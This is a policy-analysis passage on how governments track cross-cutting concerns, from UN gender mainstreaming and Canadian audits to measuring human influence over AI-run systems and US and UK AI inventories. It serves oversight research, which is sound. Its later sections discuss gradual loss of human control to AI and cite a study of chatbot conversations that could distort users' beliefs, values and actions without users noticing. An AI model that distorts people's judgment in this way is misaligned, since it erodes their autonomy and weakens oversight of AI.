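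The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Evaluation of the United Nations Entity for Gender Equality* (2015) examined the first four years of UN Women, which had far less money than its founders intended. Governments chose how much to give, and 98 per cent of the $716 million projected for 2014–15 was to come from outside the UN's regular budget. Contributions for 2012–13 were 51 per cent below the original estimate and 31 per cent below a reduced budget that UN Women's board had considered necessary.

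The evaluators nevertheless concluded that UN Women had drawn more attention to gender equality. It had helped governments reach agreement at two yearly meetings of the UN's commission on women and helped get a separate goal on gender equality into the proposed post-2015 development goals. In Colombia, its work led to more women taking part in peace talks. Results were weaker when governments had to put the standards into practice. The evaluators blamed a shortage of money and resistance in some countries, but also UN Women's very broad priorities and poor links between its headquarters and field offices.

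Some of the evidence for the greater attention is weak. The evaluators interviewed 161 people, visited five countries and surveyed staff, but much of the testimony came from UN Women's employees and partners. Those who discussed its achievements agreed that without UN Women the debate and the resulting laws "would not exist". That is hard to accept literally, because governments had adopted the Beijing Platform 15 years before UN Women was founded. The evaluation also focused on international standards and how governments and UN agencies applied them, so it provides little evidence about changes in women's lives.

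Coordinating other agencies was among UN Women's weaker points. It had some success, especially in countries where it had an office. But it had not made full use of agencies with more staff in the field, and nobody had fully defined its coordinating role.

By 2026 UN Women's existence as a separate agency was in doubt. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed merging it with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), which works on reproductive health, as part of a cost-cutting programme called UN80. The loss of American funding had made savings urgent. Cullinan (2026), in *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues*, reports that a UN team assessed the plan in April and found that the two agencies had distinct mandates and overlapped little in practice. The team still called a merger "technically sound" if certain conditions were met, such as preserving both mandates.

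The team expected yearly savings of $32–38 million once the agencies had fully merged. In 2024 UNFPA spent about $1.53 billion and UN Women $669 million, so the savings would be about 1.5 to 1.7 per cent of their joint spending. A second report, commissioned by the two agencies' boards, found that they could also save significant sums by working together more closely without merging. It warned that a merger would bring its own costs and disruption.

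Supporters of merging UN Women and UNFPA also make an argument that isn't about savings. Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, argued that a single body could speak for women with more weight, according to Truthdig's *Is the UN Rolling Back Women's Progress to Pay Its Debts?*. UN Women's history gives this some support, because it gained attention after absorbing four bodies. But those four all worked on women's equality, while UNFPA has a different subject and more than twice UN Women's budget, so it is reasonable to worry that a merger would dilute the work on equality.

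Opponents fear that combining the mandates would weaken both. Belgium, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand, Poland, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Uruguay wrote to Guterres with their reservations, as de Grado reported in *La posible fusión de ONU Mujeres y UNFPA preocupa*. They saw too little evidence of savings or better performance. More than 1,400 feminist organisations and individuals asked him to withdraw the plan and objected to creating "one larger, more exposed target". On 3 September, when the merger was still a proposal, Guterres told the General Assembly that he would consider the next steps in light of the boards' work.

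A more drastic plan under the same reforms would have closed UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV. Its board unanimously rejected closure on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). UNAIDS will keep its mandate, but with a smaller secretariat limited to four core functions, while the 11 participating UN agencies lead more of the technical work. A unit can therefore survive politically and still hand much of its work to other agencies, which may give that work less attention.

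### Does a unit let other agencies off the hook?

The privacy case offers little sign that agencies without a dedicated unit do more for a concern than agencies with one. The State Department had no comparable office, and its ordinary officials did not fill the gap. Supporters of mainstreaming plausibly worry that officials will leave a concern to the specialists once there is an office for it. For example, a road planner who knows that the equality office will review the budget may feel less need to think about pavements. But this would count against units only if agencies without one did more for the concern.

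The effect at Homeland Security seems more complicated. O'Connor Kelly placed privacy officers in each operating division, partly so that her office would not be the only one responsible for privacy. In 2006, most of the department's systems still lacked proper assessments. Some divisions may have waited for the privacy office to act, but they may equally have had too many systems and too few staff, or resisted the duty. The figures don't show which of these explanations is correct.

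A better test would follow the same departments before and after a government created a unit, and check whether their own work on the concern fell. If it did, the unit would have to achieve enough to make up the loss. If it rose, as it might when someone explains the duty or sends back poor work, the worry would be misplaced. The result may depend on whether the departments keep a formal duty. Other officials have a good excuse to ignore the concern when a unit takes over the whole duty, but a weaker one if they must still do the work and the unit examines it.

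For tracking, the worry is less serious, because one good count is enough, provided that the departments go on keeping the records behind it.

### Which survives a change of government?

The United States has tried both arrangements for privacy. The Clinton administration appointed a chief counsellor for privacy in the White House budget office. President Bush did not keep the post when he took office in 2001, despite appeals from campaigners, and the work passed to a policy analyst with little power to challenge agencies. Agencies' duty to write privacy assessments became law under Bush and remained in force. But the budget office issued its instructions late and encouraged agencies to publish their assessments only after their budgets were final, too late for the public to influence purchases. By early 2008 nobody had challenged an assessment in court, and 12 per cent of agencies still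 lacked complete written procedures for the work.

A unit can thus disappear quickly, whereas a mainstreamed duty can stay in force while few people act on it. Agencies can neglect a duty without the vote and argument that repealing it would involve. When a government closes a unit, it loses staff, expertise and often records, but the closure is easy to see. The plans for UN Women and UNAIDS drew organised opposition, and the cuts at Homeland Security led to a lawsuit. By contrast, hardly anyone noticed when Norway's aid agency let its gender action plan lapse.

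Recent UN debates suggest that a concern can also fade from ordinary business while its dedicated unit still exists. *UNGA81* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that gender equality received little attention from world leaders in September 2026. In the General Assembly's committee on economic affairs, very few speakers mentioned gender in a debate on poverty, although "Women in Development" was on the agenda. A yearly joint statement on gender and disarmament won the support of 75 countries, down from 92 in 2025. UN Women meanwhile helped to organise a separate meeting on the subject. These changes in what governments say do not show whether UN agencies have also cut back their work.

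The cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show which arrangement lasts longer on average, but they do suggest what a duty needs to survive. American agencies also resisted writing environmental impact statements, which Congress required in 1969. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the requirement's later success to judges who stopped projects when agencies ignored it, and to a White House council that told agencies how to comply.

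## What happened when agency duties were combined with a central body?

Between 2012 and 2017, United Nations organisations more than doubled the share of gender equality requirements they said they met, after a central body began asking all of them the same questions every year. In Canada, an auditor has examined departments' plans for sustainable development since the 1990s and still found gaps in their reporting in 2024. Neither central body could force agencies to improve. Agencies in both arrangements did improve their procedures, but nobody has shown that women or the environment gained much as a result.

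### The United Nations scorecard

When the UN Economic and Social Council defined gender mainstreaming in 1997, it also asked for a way to hold the whole UN system to account for it. The heads of the UN's organisations agreed on a common policy in 2006, but they did not agree on a plan for measuring it, known as UN-SWAP, until 2012. The newly founded UN Women drew up the plan with the other organisations and still runs it. *Review of the United Nations System-wide Action Plan on Gender Equality* (Kamioka and Cronin, 2019) examined the plan's first phase, from 2012 to 2017, for the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects organisations across the UN.

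The first version had 15 indicators, such as whether an organisation had a gender policy, whether its auditors looked at gender, and whether it set aside enough money. The organisation rated itself on each indicator as "exceeds requirements", "meets", "approaches", "missing" or "not applicable", with "meets" as the minimum standard. A second version, launched in 2018, has 17 indicators, including some on the results of an organisation's work.

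Each organisation collects its own data. Early in the year, the departments that handle a subject gather evidence and propose a rating. Finance staff, for example, might rate how well the organisation tracks its spending on gender equality. A focal point compiles the ratings, managers approve them, and the organisation enters them in an online system with a plan for improving the weak ones. In the first phase, UN Women had about three weeks to check all the entries. It could ask for more evidence or suggest a different rating, but the organisation decided whether to change anything. UN Women had the equivalent of two and a half posts to do this for 66 organisations and departments.

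Every year the head of UN Women sends the head of each organisation a letter that compares its ratings with those of similar organisations and names the areas to improve. For example, Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, who then held the post, sent the International Telecommunication Union its 2017 ratings with a list of gains and weak points, and offered her team's continued support. Most focal points told the inspectors that the letter helped them when they dealt with colleagues. But few organisations formally replied. UN Women did not collect information on whether they took the steps it had suggested, and told the inspectors that it does not "police" other organisations.

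### How the ratings changed

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services, which had criticised the Secretariat's gender mainstreaming in 2010, also has to rate itself. According to UN Women's *UN-SWAP 2.0 Performance 2021*, it exceeded two requirements that year, met eight, approached six and missed none, while one did not apply. It met or exceeded 63 per cent of the 16 that applied, below the averages of 70 per cent for the whole UN system and 74 per cent for the Secretariat. UN Women advised the office to improve on the six it had only approached and to assess what all its staff knew about gender, because its rating on that point had slipped. The office could have rated itself higher, so its modest score suggests that at least some organisations rate themselves honestly.

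Across the UN system, the share of ratings that met or exceeded requirements rose from 31 per cent in 2012 to 65 per cent in 2017. The rise was very uneven, as a selection of the indicators shows.

| Indicator | Organisations meeting or exceeding requirements, 2012 (%) | 2017 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors look at gender | 13 | 88 |
| Gender policy and plan | 38 | 81 |
| Staff training | 22 | 75 |
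| Tracking of spending on gender equality | 18 | 42 |
| Gender staff, and balance of women and men | 12 | 21 |
| Money set aside for gender equality | 6 | 20 |

Organisations improved most where they could meet the requirement by adopting a document or a procedure, and least where they needed money or staff posts. Decoupling would produce this pattern, though tight budgets would produce a similar one. The pattern is also evidence against organisations having simply inflated their ratings, since they could have inflated the ratings for funding too.

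UN Women calculated the 70 per cent figure for 2021 differently from the 2017 figure. It left out ratings of "not applicable", which the 2017 figure keeps in the total. Of all the ratings in 2021, 34 per cent met the requirements, 30 per cent exceeded them and 9 per cent were not applicable. Calculated the 2017 way, the 2021 result is 64 per cent, about the same as four years earlier. However, UN Women added indicators and made some of the old ones stricter in 2018, so some progress may not show in the score.

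Participation has kept growing. UN Women's *UN-SWAP participating entities* lists 75 bodies that reported in 2024, which account for over 99 per cent of the UN's budget. A similar scorecard was completed by 116 UN teams in individual countries in 2024, up from 87 the year before, according to the UN's development group, UNSDG (2025). The regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, ESCAP, reported that it met or exceeded 94 per cent of the requirements in 2024, a higher share than the Secretariat or the UN as a whole.

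### Do the ratings follow results or paperwork?

The first-phase indicators covered institutional arrangements, so the ratings were almost bound to follow procedures. For the same reason, Kamioka and Cronin left the results of development programmes out of their review. They wrote that it had "yet to be ascertained" whether an organisation that met every indicator would achieve more for women.

The inspectors found changes that went beyond documents. The International Telecommunication Union appointed a senior gender officer, and the UN's drugs and crime office created a gender programme with its own team. The network of focal points grew from 150 people to more than 400. The organisations agreed almost unanimously that the plan had helped them make progress. But much of the inspectors' evidence on this came from people who worked on gender or managed the reporting, and who therefore had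 reason to view the plan favourably.

Organisations' checks on their own ratings were weaker. Fewer than half of the focal points thought their organisation had a very effective way of making sure its ratings were accurate. The plan's designers wanted organisations to review one another, but only seven took part in the first phase. The UN's network of evaluators, UNEG, gives extra attention to one indicator, which covers whether evaluations take account of gender. UNEG's *2023 UN-SWAP Evaluation Performance Indicator Report* shows that even on this indicator, 60 per cent of organisations assessed themselves in 2023 and 40 per cent used external reviewers.

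Secrecy made the ratings harder to test. Before the first round, UN Women promised to keep each organisation's ratings confidential, partly because it thought publication would tempt staff to inflate them. The inspectors believed this promise had served its purpose. They asked UN Women to report on each organisation separately and governing bodies (the member states that supervise each organisation) to read the yearly letters. They also wanted every organisation to commission an independent assessment. In a joint reply, United Nations organisations welcomed the review and supported many of its conclusions. UN Women has since put at least some scorecards online, including the oversight office's.

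A researcher could test whether the ratings matter by comparing organisations whose scores rose quickly with those whose scores hardly moved, looking at what their projects did for women before and after.

### The Asian Development Bank's ratings at the end of a project

Staff at the World Bank apply its gender tag when they design a project. The Asian Development Bank also rates finished projects on what they did for gender equality. No other multilateral development bank does this, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Independent Evaluation report urges ADB to deepen gender equality initiatives*, which summarises a 2025 evaluation by the bank's independent evaluation department. The final rating requires somebody to check whether the project kept the promises that earned its design rating.

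The bank rates its own projects, and the independent evaluators who examined the rating system found that it did not fully capture changes in equality. Suppose a water project promises to train 200 women and to fill 40 per cent of the seats on village water committees with women. If it trains 220 women and fills 45 per cent of the seats, it earns a good rating, even if the men on the committees still make every decision. The evaluators wanted the bank to add evidence on matters such as who makes the decisions, including evidence that is hard to express in numbers.

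They also found that most projects now included some action on gender, but project designs often lacked depth. They asked for stronger incentives, which suggests that a poor rating has had few consequences for project staff.

Another recommendation was to bring the bank's gender experts together in its Gender Equality Division, from which they would support staff throughout the bank. Staff had applied the policy inconsistently, and a single division could give them all the same advice. Its experts would also depend less on the managers whose projects they assess. But they might see projects later and less often. Specialists at the European Investment Bank had seemed most useful early in a project, so the division would probably need to assign people to project teams. There is no evidence yet of how this arrangement would turn out.

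### Canada's strategies and their auditor

In 1995 Canada's Parliament passed a law that required federal departments to write sustainable development strategies and created a Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development. The commissioner works in the Auditor General's office and reports to Parliament, so departments do not control the checks on their work, though they do supply the data. Each year the commissioner chooses some departments and a theme, such as clean energy or species at risk, and compares what the departments planned with what they reported.

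The early audits were mostly critical. *Lessons Learned from Canada's Record on Sustainable Development* (2025), by the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, reviews almost three decades of that record. Its first finding is that departments had failed to set clear, measurable targets. Their 1998 strategies focused more on past accomplishments than on plans. By 2007 the strategies were still mainly exercises in compliance, and in 2008 the commissioner concluded that the government's approach over the previous decade "has not worked". There were no clear federal goals or indicators, so the auditors had nothing to measure the departments against.

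Parliament dealt with part of this problem in 2008 by requiring an overall federal strategy, which the government first produced in 2010. About 100 organisations must now write their own strategies that contribute to it. The version for 2022 to 2026 has 17 goals and 50 targets.

With clearer duties, departments improved in at least one respect. Cabinet had directed them to assess the environmental effects of their proposals, and audits from 2015 to 2017 found that they did this inconsistently or reported on it poorly. The 2018 audit found progress, although some departments still had to improve. This progress is the best sign in the record that repeated audits changed what departments did, but the auditors examined only selected departments each year, so some of the improvement may reflect which departments they chose.

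Reporting on results stayed poor. In 2021 the commissioner found that 12 departments and agencies had reported no results for almost half of the actions in their strategies. The 2024 audit of clean energy found gaps that made it unclear how far departments' work had contributed to federal targets. Canada was unlikely to meet its 2030 target for energy efficiency without more aggressive action. Auditors can report missing data to Parliament, but they can't easily supply data that departments never collected.

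A critical audit leads to publicity, advice and sometimes a correction. Parliamentary committees can question the commissioner about the findings, as one did in October 2025, when DeMarco presented the clean energy audit and other reports (DeMarco, 2025, *The Canadian Critical Minerals Strategy*). After an earlier audit, the government issued guidance to the 32 departments then writing strategies, about five months before their deadline, according to testimony on openparliament.ca (2007). In 2022 the commissioner criticised a draft poverty target for focusing too narrowly on the environment, and the government rewrote it to cover the national poverty rate.

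Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC) leads the federal strategy, and another ordinary department leads the work on the UN's development goals. Neither can compel other departments to act, and no central agency holds those departments to account if they fall behind. The lead department's own contribution can also change. In its *2024 to 2025 Departmental Sustainable Development Strategy Report*, ECCC explains that it had expected to contribute to the goal on food but that its priorities later changed.

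The Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development blames these weaknesses for much of Canada's slow progress. On an international index of the UN's development goals, Canada's score rose by 4.4 per cent between 2000 and 2024, the smallest gain in the G7. The index reflects many things besides federal strategies, including the economy and the provinces, so it is weak evidence of whether the audits helped. The 2025 document is not an audit and relies partly on interviews, including some with former commissioners, who have reason to blame the government's structure for the neglect of their advice.

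### Sweden's budget annex

Sweden tracks one part of gender equality much more simply. Since 1988, by decision of parliament, the government's yearly budget bill has included a report on how economic resources are distributed between women and men. Anne Boschini, in *Economic gender equality in Sweden*, traces the report to a 1987 goal that women should be able to support themselves from their own earnings.

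Sweden's finance ministry analyses economic gender equality for the whole government. Its *Economic gender equality 2021* (2022) compares women's and men's positions in the labour market and their disposable incomes. The report also estimates how the unemployment of 2020 affected each group and who gained from the government's reforms of 2019 to 2021. The ministry needs to know about jobs and incomes anyway, so the annex requires little extra data, and no other department has to rate itself.

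But the ministry is judging its own government's policies. It estimated in the Government of Sweden's *Economic gender equality 2021* that spending on public services during that electoral term had given more resources to women than to men. The estimate may be right, but the ministry had an interest in that result. Parliament and the public can read the annex and object, but an unfavourable figure does not oblige the government to change the budget.

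The annex has survived several changes of government, which many dedicated units did not, but it has not brought gender analysis into the rest of the government's work. The Swedish Gender Equality Agency's *Uneven governance risks leading to uneven results* found that such analysis was often missing when officials drafted laws and prepared budgets. The agency's *Economic equality* reported that the gap between men's and women's incomes was also widening. Sweden has therefore measured this inequality regularly for a long time, but its policies have not removed it.

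### What the better results had in common

The UN's ratings, Canada's environmental assessments and Sweden's annex suggest five conditions that help a combined arrangement work. The cases are few and differ in many ways, so nobody can tell how much each condition contributed.

Agencies first need a detailed duty, because it is hard to fail a vague one. The UN's indicators specified what an organisation had to do to earn each rating. Canada's auditors could not judge departments properly while the government had no clear goals, and EU governments planned better for gender equality where the law specified which tools to use. But most organisations still fell short on the UN's financial indicators, which were also detailed.

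A common method fairly clearly helps tracking, because it lets a central body compare agencies and add up their figures. The UN had one from 2012. Canada did not assess all 50 of its federal targets with a quantitative method until the Government of Canada's *2025 progress report on Canada's 2022 to 2026 Federal Sustainable Development Strategy* (2025), 30 years after it first asked departments for strategies. It is harder to say whether a common method also makes agencies act, because UN organisations got the method, the yearly letter and UN Women's support at the same time.

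The record gives only weak support for publishing results as a way to improve performance. UN organisations improved their ratings fastest while UN Women kept individual results secret, and Canadian departments reported poorly for years although the commissioner published the audits. UN organisations might have improved more if their results had been public, and Canadian departments might have done worse without published audits. Publication is still worth requiring when tracking human influence over AI-run systems, because outsiders cannot check an unpublished count.

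Support for an outside auditor comes mainly from Canada, where departments improved their environmental assessments after several critical audits. No similar group of departments went unaudited, so the improvement can't be firmly attributed to the audits. The UN's record offers indirect support, since many focal points doubted their own organisation's checks and UN Women's staff could look at each entry only briefly.

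The least tested condition is a central body with some power over an agency's money or reputation. UN Women had a little influence over reputations through its letters to the heads of organisations, but the letters did not oblige them to act. None of the central bodies that checked other agencies controlled their budgets. The Canadian commissioner points to Nordic countries that coordinate sustainable development better, and to New Zealand, where ministers assessed proposals for the 2022 budget by their social and environmental effects as well as their cost. The commissioner describes these arrangements but gives no evidence of what they achieved. A budget office could test control over money by withholding part of some agencies' funding until an outside auditor had approved their records, then comparing them with agencies funded as usual.

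## Who tracks human influence over AI-run systems now, and how well?

No public body appears to be responsible for tracking how much influence people keep over AI-run systems. Researchers have proposed ways to measure this influence but have hardly begun to use them. Governments mostly list where they use AI, and American auditors have repeatedly found those lists incomplete. Britain's financial regulators have come closer by asking firms how automated their decisions are, and the Netherlands has a unit that looks for the risks of algorithms across all sectors.

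### What there would be to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for three areas of life:

- In the economy, they would add to the usual figure for workers' share of national income. They want to know what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people.
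- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are, and how AI changes the way culture passes from person to person.
- In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They would also track AI's part in legal proceedings, policymaking and propaganda, and how far democratic mechanisms still affect what happens.

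Statistics offices already publish the workers' share of income. Counting the major decisions made mainly by AI would be much harder, because someone would have to define "major" and firms have little reason to record them. The last political measure is closest to human influence and probably the hardest to produce, since it requires knowing what governments would have done if voters had wanted something else. The complexity of laws is easier to measure, but it can grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

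*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the American research institute RAND, builds on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make joint decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a question whatever the others want. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

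Suppose three officials decide benefit appeals by majority vote. Any two can settle a case, so there are three minimal coalitions of two people each. If the office replaces one official with an AI system, three minimal coalitions remain, but only one consists entirely of people. If it replaces a second official, the two AI systems can settle a case without the remaining person. And if both run on the same model and always vote alike, that person's vote never changes the outcome. The minimal coalitions have two members at every step, so an observer would notice the change only by checking who belongs to them.

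Moon and Boudreaux think people can lose influence in three ways. AI members can replace officials, as in this example, or people can be removed from the decision altogether. The third way is agenda control, where AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. Suppose the three officials keep their seats, but an AI system picks which 50 of 500 appeals they hear. Every coalition on the panel is still human, even though 450 people have lost without a hearing. To catch this, an analyst would have to count the AI's selection of appeals as a decision too.

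In the model, the process ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A small group of people could also meet that condition, so an observer would still need to check who was in it. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could go back to human decisions. A tax office might switch off its system for a week and count how many cases its staff could still handle.

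The model suits bodies with written voting rules better than ministries, where a junior official's draft may settle a question that a minister formally decides. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests simpler signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. He and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

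A volunteer website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects recent news and indicators of AI's influence over important functions of society. This is useful, but AI can gain influence without people losing any. A doctor who uses AI to catch diseases she used to miss has given it a large part in her work and may also have more control over her patients' health.

### Using AI is not the same as losing influence

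An online forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects to many of the proposed measures because measuring AI adoption does not separate uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, for example, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many people would welcome the help. Kulveit and colleagues accept this difficulty and list how to distinguish helping people from displacing them as an open research question.

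Boudreaux is an example of the first kind of use. He told RAND that he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. He chooses what to build and can see whether it works, so AI has given him more influence over the result.

A hypothetical benefits officer illustrates the second kind. She used to decide 20 claims a day and now approves or rejects 120 recommendations from an AI system, which leaves her four minutes for each in an eight-hour day. She still signs every decision, but she rarely has time to open the file. A list of AI uses would contain one entry for Boudreaux and one for the benefits office, but it would not show that Boudreaux's influence and the officer's had moved in opposite directions.

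Even the override rate, which looks like a direct measure, is ambiguous. Suppose officers overrule 20 of 1,000 recommendations, or 2 per cent. Their oversight is excellent if the system made 20 mistakes and they caught them all, but poor if it made 100 and they caught only 20.

The forum post suggests telling the difference by sending the human overseer cases that ought to be flagged. An office could mix 50 faulty recommendations in with the ordinary ones. Officers who reject 48 of them are reading the files, while officers who reject only ten are mostly signing without reading. A reply to the post points out that such tests mainly catch the failures that testers expect. They may miss an official who notices an error but fears liability for acting on it, or an office that takes months to respond to errors its staff have reported.

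The post also suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do. It contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curating than to making. By that test, a manager who can predict how the firm's pricing system will respond to a shortage has more influence than one who can't, even if both have the authority to switch it off.

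Another suggestion is to ask people whether they feel less powerful, but evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, gives a reason for caution. After removing technical conversations such as requests for coding help, its researchers used one of their own models to rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted values in one in 2,100, and for actions out of line with a person's values in one in 6,000.

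In a separate sample of conversations, made up of those that users had chosen to rate, the potentially disempowering ones received more favorable ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or on words it had written for them. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained satisfied. People can therefore lose some control of their judgment without noticing or minding, and a satisfaction survey would miss this.

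The Anthropic study is a rare attempt to measure influence and not just use. However, it concerns individuals who seek advice from a chatbot, and Anthropic used an automated method to assess its own product. The researchers measured the potential for harm, usually without knowing what people did next. They found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether people's behaviour had changed or only the mix of users who gave feedback.

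### Which public bodies could see it

Human influence takes different forms in different sectors, and so do the records that might reveal it. The table matches sectors with the public bodies that probably have the best access to the relevant information. These matches are a judgment, and no government has assigned the work this way.

| Sector | What human influence would mean there | Body best placed to see it | What that body would probably miss |
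|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Staff can overrule a lending or trading system, and a refused customer can get the decision changed | Financial supervisors | Customers who give up without complaining |
| Work | Employers still need workers enough for a strike or a resignation to matter | Labour statistics offices | Who makes the decisions inside a firm |
| Law | Judges can and do depart from an AI recommendation, and people can win appeals | Courts | Disputes that never reach a court |
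| Decisions about individuals | People can find out that a system decided about them and have a person look again | Data protection authorities | Systems that affect people without using their personal data |
| Elections | Votes change who governs and what the government then does | Election bodies | AI's part in drafting laws after the election |
| Defence | Commanders can stop an attack, and soldiers can refuse an order | Defence ministries | Their own failings, which secrecy also hides from others |

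The table has no row for culture because there is no obvious body to track it. A media regulator might count AI-made programmes, but few would expect it to monitor friendships between people and chatbots.

Some losses of influence would not fit any of the rows, such as those that follow when a state no longer needs its citizens' taxes and service. A tax authority could see wages shrinking as a source of revenue, and a defence ministry could see machines replacing troops, but neither would normally ask how this affects voters' power.

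Defence is the hardest sector for outsiders to examine. The main American rules for reporting AI uses exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that in October 2026 the senior minority-party members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on the use of AI to inform military operations. Their questions covered the retention of AI-related documents, contracts with suppliers and cybersecurity. These legislators still have to ask whether the records exist, so they are a long way from having a yearly figure on how often commanders overrule the software.

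### The American inventories

U.S. federal agencies already track their own use of AI. A 2020 executive order required them to list their AI uses every year, and Congress later made this law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the questions and combines the answers. Each agency decides what to report about itself.

The US federal government's list of AI uses for 2025 contains 3,611 entries from 56 agencies (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half of them (1,818) were in operation or on trial (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

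It is hard to say how fast the total is growing. Both outlets give a rise of 105 per cent, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. It also counts 41 reporting agencies instead of 56. Much of the growth may also reflect a change in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that the agency's actual use had not changed much. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA had started to include research projects it used to leave out.

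In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined agencies' early AI inventories. Of 23 large civilian agencies, 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five of the 20 gave complete information for every use, and the other 15 submitted inventories with gaps or errors. Some did not say whether a system was in operation, and two listed things they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including one to each of the 15 to correct its inventory.

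Later checks on individual agencies found similar problems:

- The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, listed 126 uses in June 2025. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from March, auditors found that over a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. Several tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases were missing from the list. The public could not see 65 of the 126 entries, because the IRS considered them too sensitive or they were exempt research.
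- The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026. Its chief AI officer later said it had 139 approved ones, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). A spokesperson said the additions would appear in the next yearly inventory, so this gap may be a delay and not concealment. Its parent department has said openly that its inventory is incomplete because the law restricts what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.
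- The Small Business Administration had not consistently published its uses, as auditors reported in May in another report with the same main title, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September its inspector general called for better classification of its high-impact uses, as Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported.

Agencies often leave out information they must give about "high-impact" AI uses, OMB's label for those that need extra safeguards. In 2025 they gave the label to 445 uses, or 12 per cent of the total. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk. The FBI had nine such uses in January and had not completed any of the risk requirements for them.

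An inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Four had no documents showing that their data had been tested, although IRS staff said they had done the tests. The managers responsible told inspectors that written records would help but had not been a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. As of July 2026, the managers were still waiting for guidance from the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, on rules that had been due to take effect in April.

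Auditors have had some success. In its 2023 report, GAO told the Department of Homeland Security to fix its AI inventory, and the department's first attempt still had gaps. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that by February 2026 GAO had found the required information in the inventory. But the entries give little detail on how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, because the inventory includes only what OMB has asked for.

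### What the American forms leave out

OMB collects some information about human influence over high-impact uses. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to state whether they have trained the system's operators, built in a fail-safe and set up a process for people to appeal. Agencies choose their answers from a list of options, so an office whose appeal process has never changed a decision can give the same answer as one that reverses a third of them. OMB does not ask how many people appeal, how often staff overrule the system, or what share of decisions nobody reviews.

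The definition of "high-impact" is another problem. The Biden administration required extra information on AI that would "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is the "principal basis" for them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including FBI tools that sort incoming threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency said AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies determined that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they were presumed to be.

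Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, because such systems usually inform a person who then decides. Human influence is also most in doubt in these cases. If an official approves nearly everything a system recommends, the agency can describe the official as the decision-maker and drop the system from the high-impact list.

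OMB also allows agencies to report 20 common uses of AI collectively, without details of each one, because it considers it impracticable to describe every use of ordinary office software. The list includes sorting incoming emails by priority, summarising long reports, choosing news articles for staff to read and writing first drafts. Each is harmless enough in a single office, but they also let AI shape what officials see before they decide, which is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. If human influence declined in this way, the inventories would contain very little about it.

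### Britain's transparency records

Britain's government publishes fewer records but asks for more detail about the people involved. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first issued in 2021, public bodies describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. Since 2024 the government has required its central departments to use the standard.

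In the template's section on decision-making, a department explains how the tool fits into the process, what information it gives to staff, how often they use it, what people decide or review, what training they receive, and how someone can appeal. A reader can learn from a good record where a person can intervene, which is seldom clear from an American entry.

Departments were slow to publish records. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the public collection held 33 as of January, more than three years after the standard appeared. Departments have added others since. There is no full public list of the tools the standard covers, so nobody outside government can calculate what share is missing.

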